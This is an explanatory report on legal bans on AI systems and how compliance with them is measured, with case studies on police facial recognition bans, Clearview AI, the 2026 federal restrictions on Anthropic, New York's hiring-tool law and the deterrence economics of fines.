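# Bans on AI systems: compliance, side effects and the evidence needed to lift them

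## What is a ban on an AI system, and how is its success judged?

A ban on an AI system is a binding rule that forbids organisations from developing, selling or using a class of AI systems or one named system. A moratorium is a ban that lawmakers intend to end on a set date or once a stated condition is met. Such rules are fairly recent. In 2019, San Francisco barred its departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. In 2023, an order from Italy's data protection authority led OpenAI to withdraw the chatbot ChatGPT there for about four weeks. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has outlawed certain AI practices since February 2025. In October 2025, a public statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform people at essentially every mental task.

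The word "binding" excludes much of what newspapers call a halt. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the level of cyber capability classed as critical in its own safety policy, and it paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Perez notes in *The Law of Stop* (2026), a survey of the legal powers to halt AI systems, that development of the model continued. The pause was not binding, because OpenAI had written the policy and could rewrite it. A binding rule is one that somebody else makes and can punish an organisation for breaking.

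### Kinds of ban

Bans can be sorted by what they forbid. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the AI rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no developer of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), including the EU, Brazil, Korea and the United Kingdom. In its terms, a capability prohibition concerns what a system can do, however it is used; the proposed ban on superintelligence would be one. A use prohibition concerns an application or a setting, such as police searching for faces in a crowd. An outcome prohibition concerns a specified harmful result, regardless of the system's design or anyone's intent.

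A ban can target a capability, a use or an outcome, and the target determines where an inspector has to look. Inspectors can test for a capability before release. They can detect a forbidden use only from what users do, and a forbidden outcome only after someone has suffered it, so enforcement has to rest on incident reports and liability. Of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues found, 90 forbid a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of the use prohibitions are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability prohibitions. Most capability prohibitions are therefore guidance rather than bans as defined above. The sample excludes the United States, China and military rules, and it covers only what the texts require, with no evidence on how anyone responds to them.

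Bans also differ by the stage at which they apply: development, sale or use. Perez examined forty instruments for AI governance, from statutes to technical standards and company policies, and asked what each would halt. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything, and they apply to running systems, services and products on the market. Existing law therefore hardly covers development, the stage that matters most to those who fear superintelligence. Commitments to hold back development or deployment appear only in documents without legal force: the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024. A California bill, S.B. 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down a training run, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

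Bans also differ in form. An absolute ban admits no exceptions, whereas a conditional ban exempts anyone who meets listed conditions. Schwab and colleagues also count restrictions, which limit an activity without forbidding it. Another form is the suspension of a single product, which usually requires a triggering event. In Vietnam, state agencies can require the temporary suspension of a system after a serious incident. In China, regulators can order a generative AI service to suspend if its provider refuses to correct unlawful content.

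Absolute bans are the least equipped for enforcement, although they look the firmest. Of the 39 absolute bans that Schwab and colleagues mapped, 27 name no mechanism for detecting a breach. Their explanation is that absolute bans tend to appear in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints or ordinary policing, while conditional bans mostly belong to administrative regimes that already have a supervisor.

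### The practices that Article 5 forbids

Article 5 of the AI Act is the best-known set of binding AI prohibitions, and it combines several of these kinds. The amended text, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, lists ten practices. Two concern influence over behaviour: manipulating or deceiving people, and exploiting their age, disability or social situation, where either is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Two concern images: sexual or intimate depictions of identifiable people without their consent, and child sexual abuse material. Two concern judgements about character: social scoring that leads to unjustified or out-of-context ill-treatment, and predicting crime from profiling or personality alone. The other four are biometric: building face databases by untargeted scraping, inferring emotions at work or in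 education (except for medical or safety purposes), sorting people by biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation, and live remote identification of people by police in public places.

Eight of the ten bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The other two, on images, came with an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's page *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. They are due to apply from 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps and AI systems*. The maximum fine for breaching Article 5 is 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

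The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that the Act's prohibitions apply to practices and leave the underlying technology lawful. The ban on live biometric identification by police, for example, covers only use, so a company does not breach it by selling the system. Member states may also authorise use for three purposes: searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; and pursuing suspects in listed serious crimes. Each use needs prior approval from a court or an independent authority, though in an emergency police may begin first and apply within 24 hours.

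A supplier breaches the new bans on images if its system exists to make the banned images, or if the system foreseeably and reproducibly makes them and lacks reasonable safeguards against doing so. The second test requires a judgement about the quality of the safeguards, so of two image generators with the same underlying ability, one may be banned and the other allowed because it has better filters.

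The Act does not cover systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The limits of this second exclusion are unclear, because the European Commission's guidelines count in-house development as "putting into service", which the Act regulates. The Future of Privacy Forum says the two positions need clarification.

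### Compliance and why it is hard to count

In this report, a ban is judged by how far organisations obey it, what side effects it has, and what would have to be true for it to be lifted.

The compliance rate is the share of organisations bound by a ban that obey it, or the share of forbidden acts that have stopped. The result depends heavily on the denominator. Suppose a ban on a search tool binds 200 public bodies, of which 50 used the tool beforehand and 10 carry on as before. Compliance is 190 out of 200, or 95%, among all the bodies bound, but 40 out of 50, or 80%, among those that had used the tool. If the 10 were the heaviest users and ran 60% of all the searches, the ban has stopped only 40% of the searches. All three figures are correct, so readers learn very little from a compliance rate unless they know its denominator.

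Hidden use inflates the numerator of the compliance rate. Evasion means continuing the forbidden activity in secret, through a third party or under another description. If another 10 of the 50 former users do so, true compliance among them is 60%, while the records still show 80%. More generally, if inspectors find v breaches and each breach has a probability q of being discovered, the best estimate of the true number is v/q. This estimate depends heavily on q, which is usually unknown. Five known offenders among the 50 former users would imply ten in all and a compliance rate of 80% if q is one half, but fifty in all and a compliance rate of zero if q is one tenth.

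There is reason to think the chance of detecting a breach is often low. Of the 127 prohibitions in the middle-power study, 56% do not specify who would detect a breach. Of the rest, more than half rely on the regulated organisation to monitor itself, and only 14%, or about 6% of all 127, identify an outside monitor. These figures describe only the wording of the rules, and a journalist or employee may expose a breach even where the rules make no provision for detection. Still, a low count of breaches under such rules is weak evidence of compliance.

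To know what share of an activity a ban has stopped, one must know how much of it there was, and organisations seldom keep a public register of tools that might embarrass them. Strictly, the comparison should be with what would have happened without the ban, since some users would have dropped the tool anyway, but nobody can observe that directly. It is also sometimes unclear whom the rule binds. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty binding instruments and found that fifteen impose obligations without defining the class of general-purpose AI they apply to.

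Article 5 has most of these problems. In early 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no announced enforcement action, a year after the prohibitions began to apply and about half a year after authorities gained the power to enforce them. This could equally mean that everybody complied or that nobody was checking. Ireland's draft law would divide responsibility among the central bank, the workplace relations commission, the media regulator and the data protection commission, so no single office would hold all the numbers. Breaches can also be hard to recognise. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, warns that each case needs its own assessment. The Act does require police to notify authorities of each use of live biometric identification, which should in time yield a count of declared uses, but not of undeclared ones.

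### Side effects and the basic sum

Full compliance would not show that a ban had worked, because the forbidden activity, or its harm, may move to other tools, suppliers or countries. This is called displacement. Unlike evasion, it does not have to break any rule. For example, a firm that loses one image generator and lawfully switches to a worse one has fully complied with the ban.

Over-compliance is the opposite error, giving up more than the ban forbids because the line is unclear or because nobody can police it precisely. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Its compliance rate would be perfect, but that figure would not reflect the loss to American customers, whom the order had left free to use the models.

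A simple sum brings compliance and displacement together. Let the harm from an activity before the ban be 1, and suppose that harm is proportional to the amount of activity. If a share c of the activity stops, the ban at first prevents harm of c. If a share s of that prevented harm then reappears elsewhere, the amount cs has to come off again, which leaves

c − cs = c(1 − s).

With c = 0.8 and s = 0.5, the ban removes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40% of the harm, not counting the ban's downsides. Out of every 100 units of harm, 80 stop at first, 40 of those return by another route, and 60 remain.

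A ban with much lower compliance can remove just as much harm. With compliance of c = 0.5 and displacement of s = 0.2, the reduction is also 40%. Starting from c = 0.8 and s = 0.5, raising compliance by ten percentage points removes a further 5% of the original harm, while cutting displacement by ten points removes a further 8%. Putting all effort into catching offenders may therefore be a mistake. Displacement can also exceed 1 if users move to more harmful tools. At s = 1.25, a ban with 80% compliance increases total harm by 20%.

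Among other simplifications, the sum treats every unit of activity as equally harmful, although the organisations that obey may well be the careful ones. If the 80% of activity that stops had caused only 40% of the harm, c should be 0.4, and the ban removes 20%. The sum also treats c and s as separate, although stricter enforcement could raise both by driving users elsewhere.

Risk does not fall in proportion to compliance when one offender can do most of the damage. Suppose each of ten developers independently has a 50% chance of causing some catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 99.9%. If eight of them stop and none of their work moves elsewhere, the chance is still 75%, so 80% compliance has cut the risk by only a quarter. When each developer's risk is smaller, the reduction is closer to proportional, but for a ban on superintelligence this objection could matter more than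 any dispute over s.

The sum omits a ban's side effects by design. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, describe a "Misuse-Use Tradeoff", in which a restriction on what AI can do may reduce legitimate use more than misuse. For example, filters on the image generator DALL-E 2 blocked a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. Anderljung and Hazell still defend restrictions on capabilities where the potential harm is high, other measures are insufficient and a targeted way to intervene exists. Whether a 40% reduction in harm is worth having therefore depends on what else the ban removes, which c and s do not measure.

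Finally, the sum describes a single moment. Harm, compliance and the availability of substitutes all change while a ban is in force, so a ban that did more good than harm in one year may not in the next. A ban therefore needs a lifting criterion, the condition that must hold before it ends or relaxes. None of the forty instruments in Perez's survey fully specifies when a halted system may resume, and none of the 127 prohibitions in the middle-power study defines a threshold of capability at which it takes effect. A regulator who cannot define that threshold will also have trouble naming the test result that should end the ban.

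## How often are existing bans on AI obeyed?

Most evidence on compliance with AI bans comes from breaches that journalists, auditors or officials happened to find, so it shows the minimum number of breaches but not the rate. The nearest thing to a compliance rate comes from a study of a New York City law on hiring software, but the researchers could not tell how many employers the law covered.

### Police facial recognition in the United States

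Twenty-one cities or counties in 11 states, plus the state of Vermont, had banned police from using facial recognition by 2024, according to an industry association's count in Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others to do it for them*. The software compares a face from a source such as a street camera with a database of photographs, such as mugshots, and returns possible matches. A city's ban typically binds its own police and other departments, but not the next town's police, state and federal agencies or, in most cities, private businesses. The known ways around the bans rely on these exempt organizations.

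In early 2021 The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, reviewed 17 bans on facial recognition. Its article *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* reports that officials in six cities (Pittsburgh, Boston, Alameda, Madison, Northampton and Easthampton) said police could still receive the results of searches that somebody else had run. Pittsburgh's ordinance exempts technology operated by another government body, and a councillor who voted for it under protest told his colleagues, "This does not stop facial recognition." Easthampton's police said they could accept a match from another force but not from a business, while Madison's said they could accept one from a business.

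Police who use such exemptions are obeying the ban, even if the ban then has little effect. The review did not count searches, so it does not show whether police in the other eleven cities complied. Officials may also have misread their own rules. Northampton's police chief said her department could use results from outside agencies and businesses, but Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union replied that the city's ban has no exemptions and forbids spending any resources on facial recognition, including staff time. If Marlow is right, officers there could break the ban while believing they were obeying it.

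San Francisco, which banned facial recognition in 2019, has the longest record. In 2020 its police circulated a photograph of a man suspected of firing a gun. The Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, a partnership of federal, state and local agencies, ran the picture through face-matching software and sent back a name. The city's ban does not apply to the centre, whose director told The Markup that it runs a face search whenever it receives an identification request. City officials insisted that the ban prevented the police from using the name. The police said that several officers had already recognised the man, and that the department would not be able to use such identifications in future.

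In 2024 the Washington Post reported that San Francisco's police had asked outside agencies for at least five facial recognition searches since the ban took effect. The figure comes from a summary the department gave to the county's board of supervisors, according to the part of the Post's article that Techdirt quotes. According to the summary, none of the searches produced a match, so it seems to leave out the 2020 case, perhaps because the police had asked for help with a photograph rather than for a face search. If so, officers can receive a match without making a request that the department would count.

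Austin's rule is stricter because, with certain exceptions, it bars city employees from using both facial recognition software and information obtained through it. The Post nevertheless found that Austin police had recorded 13 requests to a neighbouring force for facial recognition searches, some of which led to arrests. An officer in the suburb of Leander ran several of these searches through his department's account with Clearview AI, a company that matches faces against pictures from the public internet, and emailed most of the results to Austin. Clearview forbids police customers to share their accounts, but they were still able to share the results. The city said it had not known about the practice and was investigating. Because Austin's rule also covers the information, this looks like evasion through a third party, although the exceptions may have allowed some of the searches.

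Both counts are minimums because they include only searches that somebody recorded. *Police Are Getting Around Legally Banned Facial Recognition* (PetaPixel, 2024) notes that the Post relied on public records requests and documents from anonymous sources. Police often do not record their face searches. The Markup describes Miami arrest reports that mentioned only "investigative means", and a Jacksonville drug case in which the police report omitted the face search that had identified the suspect. In many places prosecutors do not have to tell defendants about these searches either, so court files do not fill the gap.

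Still, five searches in about four years is very few for the police of a large city. *The use of facial recognition technologies by law enforcement authorities* (Tracol, 2025), a legal survey of the United States and the European Union, cites a report that New York City's police used the technology 22,000 times between 2017 and 2021. New York's force is far larger, so suppose that without a ban San Francisco's police would have run one search for every hundred in New York, or 220. Five searches would then mean that the ban had stopped about 98% of them. If only one outside search in ten appeared in the department's summary, the true number would be 50, and the ban would have stopped 77%. Neither percentage is a measurement, because the 220 is an assumption, but the ban could have stopped most searches even though some evasion is proven.

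Much more activity escaped the rules in New Orleans. A 2022 ordinance, which replaced an outright ban, let police use facial recognition only for specified violent crimes and only through trained examiners at a state centre. Several examiners had to agree independently on a match before the centre sent it to police, according to ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*. Meanwhile, a non-profit, Project NOLA, was running about 200 cameras with facial recognition on private property. Officers with its app received an alert and a location whenever a camera picked out someone on a wanted list. Police had used the system in dozens of arrests since 2023, according to The Marshall Project's *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move*, which draws on a Washington Post investigation.

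It is disputed whether those arrests involved breaches of the ordinance. Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash* reports that the police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, suspended the alerts in April 2025 after concluding that they probably violated it. Rafael Goyeneche of the Metropolitan Crime Commission, a local non-profit, argues in its *Face value* that "technically, no law was broken", because a provision lets police use results they did not request from a system they do not control. The suspension applied only to the city's own police. Project NOLA's director said in Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) that the group was still sending matches to the state police and federal agencies in September 2025.

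Police can use facial recognition without some of their overseers knowing, as happened in Milwaukee, which had no ban at the time. At a public meeting on 5 February 2026, a member of the commission that oversees the police asked whether they were still using the technology. An inspector said that they were, "as needed". Another commissioner said she had not known, according to *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee* (Morales and Gutierrez, 2026). If overseers can miss open, lawful use, they are unlikely to notice use that police conceal because of a ban.

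The next day the Milwaukee department announced that its chief would ban all its members from using facial recognition. That directive binds officers, but the department can withdraw it. Blake (2026) reports in *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers in Milwaukee's criminal justice system* that the police had stopped by September, though cases involving earlier searches were still passing through the courts. Anyone looking for breaches in court records therefore has to check the date of the search, since a trial held after a ban may rely on a search made before it.

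### Clearview AI and staff who use forbidden tools

European regulators have also issued orders against Clearview AI itself. In late 2021 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, ordered Clearview to stop collecting photographs of people in France and to delete those it held. Clearview did not respond. The CNIL fined it 20 million euros in October 2022 and added a penalty of 5.2 million in 2023 because the company had sent no proof of compliance. The Dutch authority fined it 30.5 million euros in 2024 and said that the violations had continued after its investigation. Clearview says that it has no office or customers in the EU and that EU data protection law does not apply to it.

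According to the regulators, Clearview has openly disobeyed the orders. It is the only company they bound, so offenders are easy to count, but the forbidden acts are much harder to count. Nobody outside Clearview can see how many European faces have been added to or removed from its database since the orders, or work it out from whether the company has paid its fines.

Evidence on compliance inside companies comes from staff surveys. In a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, published by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, almost half of employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies. These breaches can include pasting confidential figures into a chatbot the company allows, as well as using a forbidden tool, so the share of staff who ignore an outright ban could be higher or lower. Respondents may also have hidden breaches or not realised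 they had committed them.

### The 2026 restrictions on Anthropic

In 2026 the US government's own agencies and suppliers had to comply with a ban on Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to waive two limits in its Pentagon contract, on mass domestic surveillance and on fully autonomous weapons, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). On 27 February President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using its technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of defence work.

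Even the deadline was unclear. According to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech over AI safety dispute*, most agencies had to stop at once and only the Pentagon had six months. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, described a six-month phase-out for any agency already using the technology, including the Commerce Department, a national laboratory and the border agency. An agency other than the Pentagon that was still running Anthropic's Claude in April was therefore violating the ban by PBS's account but not by FedScoop's.

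Several civilian agencies, including the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services, quickly said they were obeying the ban, and the General Services Administration removed Anthropic from two government purchasing channels, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). Unlike the removal, which is observable, the statements are the agencies' own accounts of their compliance.

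Later evidence is mixed. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* reports that, according to purchasing records, the Federal Communications Commission ordered Claude in May and again in July. The Energy Department's top technology official said that "everybody wants" Claude. According to press reports, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's Mythos model. When federal judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, she cited the use of Mythos as a reason to doubt that the government's security concerns were sincere. The commission's two purchases are well documented, but they were breaches only if the directive still bound the commission at the time, and its legality was in dispute for most of the year.

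The Pentagon appears to have complied late. Its six-month deadline was the end of August. El Colombiano, citing the BBC, reports in *El Pentágono dejó de utilizar las herramientas de Anthropic como Claude* that it missed this deadline because the military had built Claude into Maven Smart System, its platform for organising and processing intelligence. El Colombiano also reports that military staff used Claude in operations against Iran during the dispute. Use before the deadline was allowed. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. A spokesperson has since said that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Outsiders cannot check this, especially on classified networks.

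There is no compliance figure for contractors. Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to bar them and their partners from any commercial activity with Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). In March Goodwin described many contractors as scrambling to learn whether the restrictions applied to them, and Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, also report caution among contractors. Some of that caution may be over-compliance. The appeals court's ruling concerns only the Pentagon's systems and defence contracts, but a firm that removed Claude from its civilian projects to be safe would appear exceptionally obedient in any count.

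### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, is the one case in which researchers drew a sample of organisations and checked each of them. The law covers software that scores or ranks candidates and substantially assists or replaces a human decision. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) quotes the city as saying that the law "prohibits" employers from using such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public and candidates have received notice. Despite that wording, the law amounts to a duty to audit. It sets no standard for the result, so an employer may keep using a tool that does badly in its audit.

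For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each, in October and November 2023. They and the researchers who checked their findings found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice. Eleven employers had published both.

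About 5% of the sample had therefore posted an audit, but this is not a compliance rate, because the law lets employers decide whether it applies to them. A tool falls under the law only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two employers can use identical software and differ in whether they need an audit, and neither has to tell anyone how it decided whether the law applied.

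*Null Compliance* lists seven possible reasons for a missing posting. Three are innocent: the employer uses no such tool, sends its notices by email or post, or has published the documents where the students did not find them. Three would be breaches: the employer does not know about the law, is using a tool while still looking for an auditor, or has completed an audit and withheld it. The seventh is that the employer has decided the law does not cover its tool, and only someone who knows how its recruiters use the scores can tell whether it is right. A missing posting alone therefore does not show whether a particular employer is complying.

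The compliance rate depends heavily on how many employers the law covers. If it applied to all 391, the 18 that posted reports would represent 5% compliance with the duty to publish. If it applied to 90, the rate would be 20%, and if it applied only to the 18 that posted, 100%. "Null compliance" is the term for this situation, in which researchers can count the employers that visibly comply but not those that fail to.

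Replies from employers did not settle whether they had obeyed the law. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs in order to comply, so an employer with nothing on its website may have obeyed the law completely.

The numerator of 18 reports is also uncertain. One employer published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool fell outside the law, which suggests over-compliance. Employers also appear to withhold unfavourable audits. An audit divides the rate at which a tool selects one group by the rate for the most-selected group, and by convention a ratio below 0.8 raises suspicion of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that threshold. Several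 auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then broke the law by declining to publish it. The number of such clients is unknown. Few audits were public even a year later. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for all of them and had found 44 reports by early November 2024.

The city's own figures suggest much better compliance, because its inspectors missed many potential breaches. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises an audit of the city's enforcement that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 published bias audits and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same set and found at least 17 potential cases. If all 17 are genuine and include the one the city found, the inspectors detected at most 1 in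 17 breaches, or about 6%. Even that would overstate detection across the whole system, since the review covered only employers that had published something.

Complaints were also a poor source of evidence. The city relied on them to start investigations, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its telephone hotline never reached the responsible department. *Null Compliance* notes that its researchers knew of no complaints. Because the hotline worked so poorly, the absence of complaints is weak evidence that employers were obeying the law.

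### Article 5 of the EU's AI Act

No one has measured compliance with Article 5 in a comparable way, and the lack of announced enforcement actions as of early 2026 does not show whether its bans are obeyed. The new ban on systems that make intimate images without consent applies only from 2 December 2026, so it has no compliance record yet. Offering such a system before then may still break other laws.

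Tracol lists 16 EU member states whose police use facial recognition in criminal investigations. They apply it to recorded footage after an incident, which Article 5 does not forbid. The article bans police only from using it for live identification in public places, with exceptions, so the spread of facial recognition among European police is not evidence of disobedience.

Tracol does conclude that two earlier court rulings on live facial recognition have not been applied in practice. In 2020 the English Court of Appeal ruled against its use by South Wales Police, and in 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia over its use in the Moscow underground. Police in both places continued to use the technology. The Welsh case is weak evidence of disobedience. The court found the use proportionate and objected that officers had too much discretion over where to deploy the cameras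 and whom to put on the watch-list, so a force that adopted clear rules could lawfully carry on. The Russian case is stronger evidence, though Russia had left the human rights convention the year before the judgment and had little reason to comply.

### The cases compared

The table separates rates from counts of known breaches or uses. Its three rates measure the share of bans with acknowledged exemptions, the share of workers who admit to breaking a policy, and the share of employers who have posted an audit, so none of them is a compliance rate for a ban.

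| Case | Who had to comply | What was counted, and by whom | Result | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US facial recognition bans, 2021 | Police in the cities with the 17 bans reviewed | Bans whose exemptions officials acknowledged, by The Markup | 6 of 17 | Rate, but of exemptions |
| San Francisco, 2019 onwards | City police | Searches requested from outside agencies, by the police themselves | At least 5 | Known uses, a minimum |
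| Austin, to 2024 | City police and other staff | Recorded requests to a neighbouring force, by the Washington Post | 13 | Probable breaches, a minimum |
| New Orleans, 2023–2025 | City police | Arrests that used private alerts, by the Washington Post | Dozens | Known uses, legality disputed |
| Clearview AI, 2021 onwards | One company | Failure to comply with orders, by the French and Dutch regulators | Non-compliance in both countries | Known breaches, on the regulators' account |
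| Workplace policies, 2025 | Employees in 47 countries | Admitted breaches of any AI policy, by the University of Melbourne and KPMG | Almost half | Rate, self-reported and broader than bans |
| Anthropic, civilian agencies, 2026 | Federal agencies | Public statements, reported by Goodwin, and purchases, reported by FedScoop | 3 departments declared compliance; 1 agency placed 2 orders | Declarations and possible breaches |
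| Anthropic, Pentagon, 2026 | Defense Department | Its own statement to MeriTalk | Use has ceased, reportedly after the deadline | Declaration |
| Local Law 144, employers, 2023 | Unknown share of 391 employers | Posted audit reports, by *Null Compliance* | 18 of 391 (5%) | Rate of posting |
| Local Law 144, inspections, 2023–2025 | Employers behind 32 published audits | Cases of non-compliance, by the city and then by the State Comptroller | 1 against at least 17 | Potential breaches |
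| AI Act, Article 5, to early 2026 | Suppliers and users in the EU | Announced enforcement actions, by the Future of Privacy Forum | None known | No measure of compliance |

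## What decides whether an organisation obeys a ban?

An organisation that cared only about money would obey a ban whenever breaking it cost more, on average, than it brought in. Economists model law-breaking this way. The model gives a useful first guess at compliance, although studies of real companies support it only weakly.

### The deterrence model

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of his 1968 essay, assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. For a company, let G be the extra profit from breaking a ban, F the fine, and p the chance that the authorities detect and punish the breach. If the company is indifferent to risk, a breach is worth on average

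p(G − F) + (1 − p)G = G − pF.

Exposure may also cost the company customers, staff or investors. If R is the average loss from this damage to its reputation, the company obeys when

pF + R > G.

G depends on what the company could lawfully do instead. If a legal tool works almost as well as the banned one, G is small and even a weak penalty may be enough.

The top fine under the AI Act is €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion risks up to €700 million. If the chance of detection and punishment is 5%, the expected fine is 0.05 × €700 million = €35 million. Leaving reputation aside, a breach that earns €50 million then has an expected profit of €15 million. If exposure would also cost the company €400 million in lost business, and the chance of exposure is also 5%, the expected cost rises by €20 million to €55 million, and obeying becomes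 cheaper than the breach.

The chance of being fined for breaking a ban can be as low as 5%, because several steps have to succeed first. Parker and Nielsen, in *Compliance*, a guide to predicting how people respond to regulation, treat inspection, detection and sanction as separate risks. If a regulator inspects 20% of companies, finds the breach in half of the offenders it inspects, and punishes half of those it catches, the overall chance is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5%. Managers' decisions depend on the risk they perceive, which may be far from the true figure.

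The €700 million is also a maximum. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, which reproduces the amended Article 99 of the Act, lists what authorities must weigh in setting a fine, including the company's gains, its cooperation and whether it acted on purpose. A fine equal to the gain would deter a calculating company only if detection were certain. If the chance of punishment is 5%, the fine has to be 20 times the gain.

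Relative to turnover, the ceiling is highest for mid-sized companies. Above a turnover of €500 million, the 7% limit applies. Small and medium-sized enterprises face whichever limit is lower, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million risks at most €700,000. A company with a turnover of €100 million is too big for this concession and risks €35 million, or 35% of its turnover. Each member state decides how far its public bodies can be fined, so F could be zero for them in some countries, including for the police forces that the ban on live face recognition chiefly concerns.

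Doubling the fine has the same effect in the formula as doubling the chance of punishment, and it costs the state much less. Becker shows that the two effects are equal only for offenders who are indifferent to risk. Those who dislike risk respond more to a larger fine, and those who like it respond more to a higher chance of punishment. He cites research on seven serious crimes in the United States in which the chance of punishment usually had the larger effect. Those offenders were individuals, and companies may differ. He also notes that courts may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very harsh, in which case raising F lowers p.

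### How well penalties work on companies

In *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014), Simpson, Rorie and colleagues reviewed the evidence on whether laws, inspections and punishments reduce offending by companies and their staff. They found 265 eligible studies and calculated 25 average effects. Sixteen of these pointed towards deterrence, but only four of the 16 were statistically significant.

Punishment alone did poorly. Across ten company-level results, the average correlation between punitive sanctions and less offending was 0.083, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.18, which is compatible with either no effect or a modest one. Combinations of measures did slightly better, with an average correlation of 0.114 across six results and an interval from 0.01 to 0.22. They accounted for about 1.3% of the variation in offending.

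Findings conflict on whether regulatory policy, which includes inspections, deters companies. Eight comparisons between groups of companies showed a significant deterrent effect, while 18 correlations pointed slightly the other way. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a later analysis of 80 effects from 58 studies, found that regulatory policy was the only single type of measure that significantly deterred companies, and that even this result was inconsistent.

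These figures do not show that fines are useless. Most of the averages in the 2014 review rest on fewer than ten studies, and few studies could establish whether the enforcement or the change in behaviour came first. Regulators tend to inspect and fine companies they already suspect, so enforcement can coincide with more offending even where it works. But the less rigorous studies tended to find stronger deterrent effects, so better research might shrink the estimates further.

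Ishwardat, van Steenbergen and colleagues (2024), in *Stimulating Regulatory Compliance and Ethical Behavior of Organizations*, similarly concluded from 35 studies that sanctions had mixed results and inspections worked better. The review was not systematic, a Dutch financial regulator paid for most of it, and 34 of the studies covered only Western countries. The studies most often examined paper-making and finance, so applying the results to AI is a matter of judgement. Still, the results suggest that a forecaster should consider how often inspectors will visit before considering the maximum fine.

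### Other reasons for obeying and disobeying

Becker's model has a term for a person's willingness to break the law but does not explain where it comes from. Parker and Nielsen's guide partly addresses this. Seven of its 14 questions concern enforcement and respect for the regulator, and the other seven cover what would lead an organisation to comply if nobody enforced the rule.

One influence is legitimacy. Some managers obey a ban because they agree with its purpose, and others because they think people should obey even mistaken laws. Agreement with the US government's ban on Anthropic seemed weak at the Energy Department, where Claude was still in demand. Habit also matters, because once an industry has built a rule into its standard contracts and software, employees follow it without knowing it exists.

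Some organisations disobey because they cannot comply, or cannot comply in time, as reportedly happened when the Pentagon had to drop Claude. A small firm may not know that software it bought contains a banned function. Higher fines do little to solve either problem, but a longer transition or technical help might. Greater capacity does not guarantee obedience, however. Parker and Nielsen point out that a company with money and expertise is also better at gaming a rule or disputing its meaning with the regulator.

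Unclear definitions make a ban easier to contest. An employer with a plausible argument that New York City's law on hiring tools does not cover its software faces a smaller risk of punishment, because the city must both find the tool and win the argument. If the city would win only half the time, the probability of punishment, p, is halved.

Pressure can also come from customers, investors and trading partners. A large customer can require suppliers to certify that they use no banned system, and can penalise them without proving a breach in court. An insurer could do the same by refusing to cover claims arising from banned systems. These pressures favour compliance only if those applying them dislike the banned activity. Customers who want it will reward suppliers that keep offering it. A police department has no customers to lose, although it answers to elected officials.

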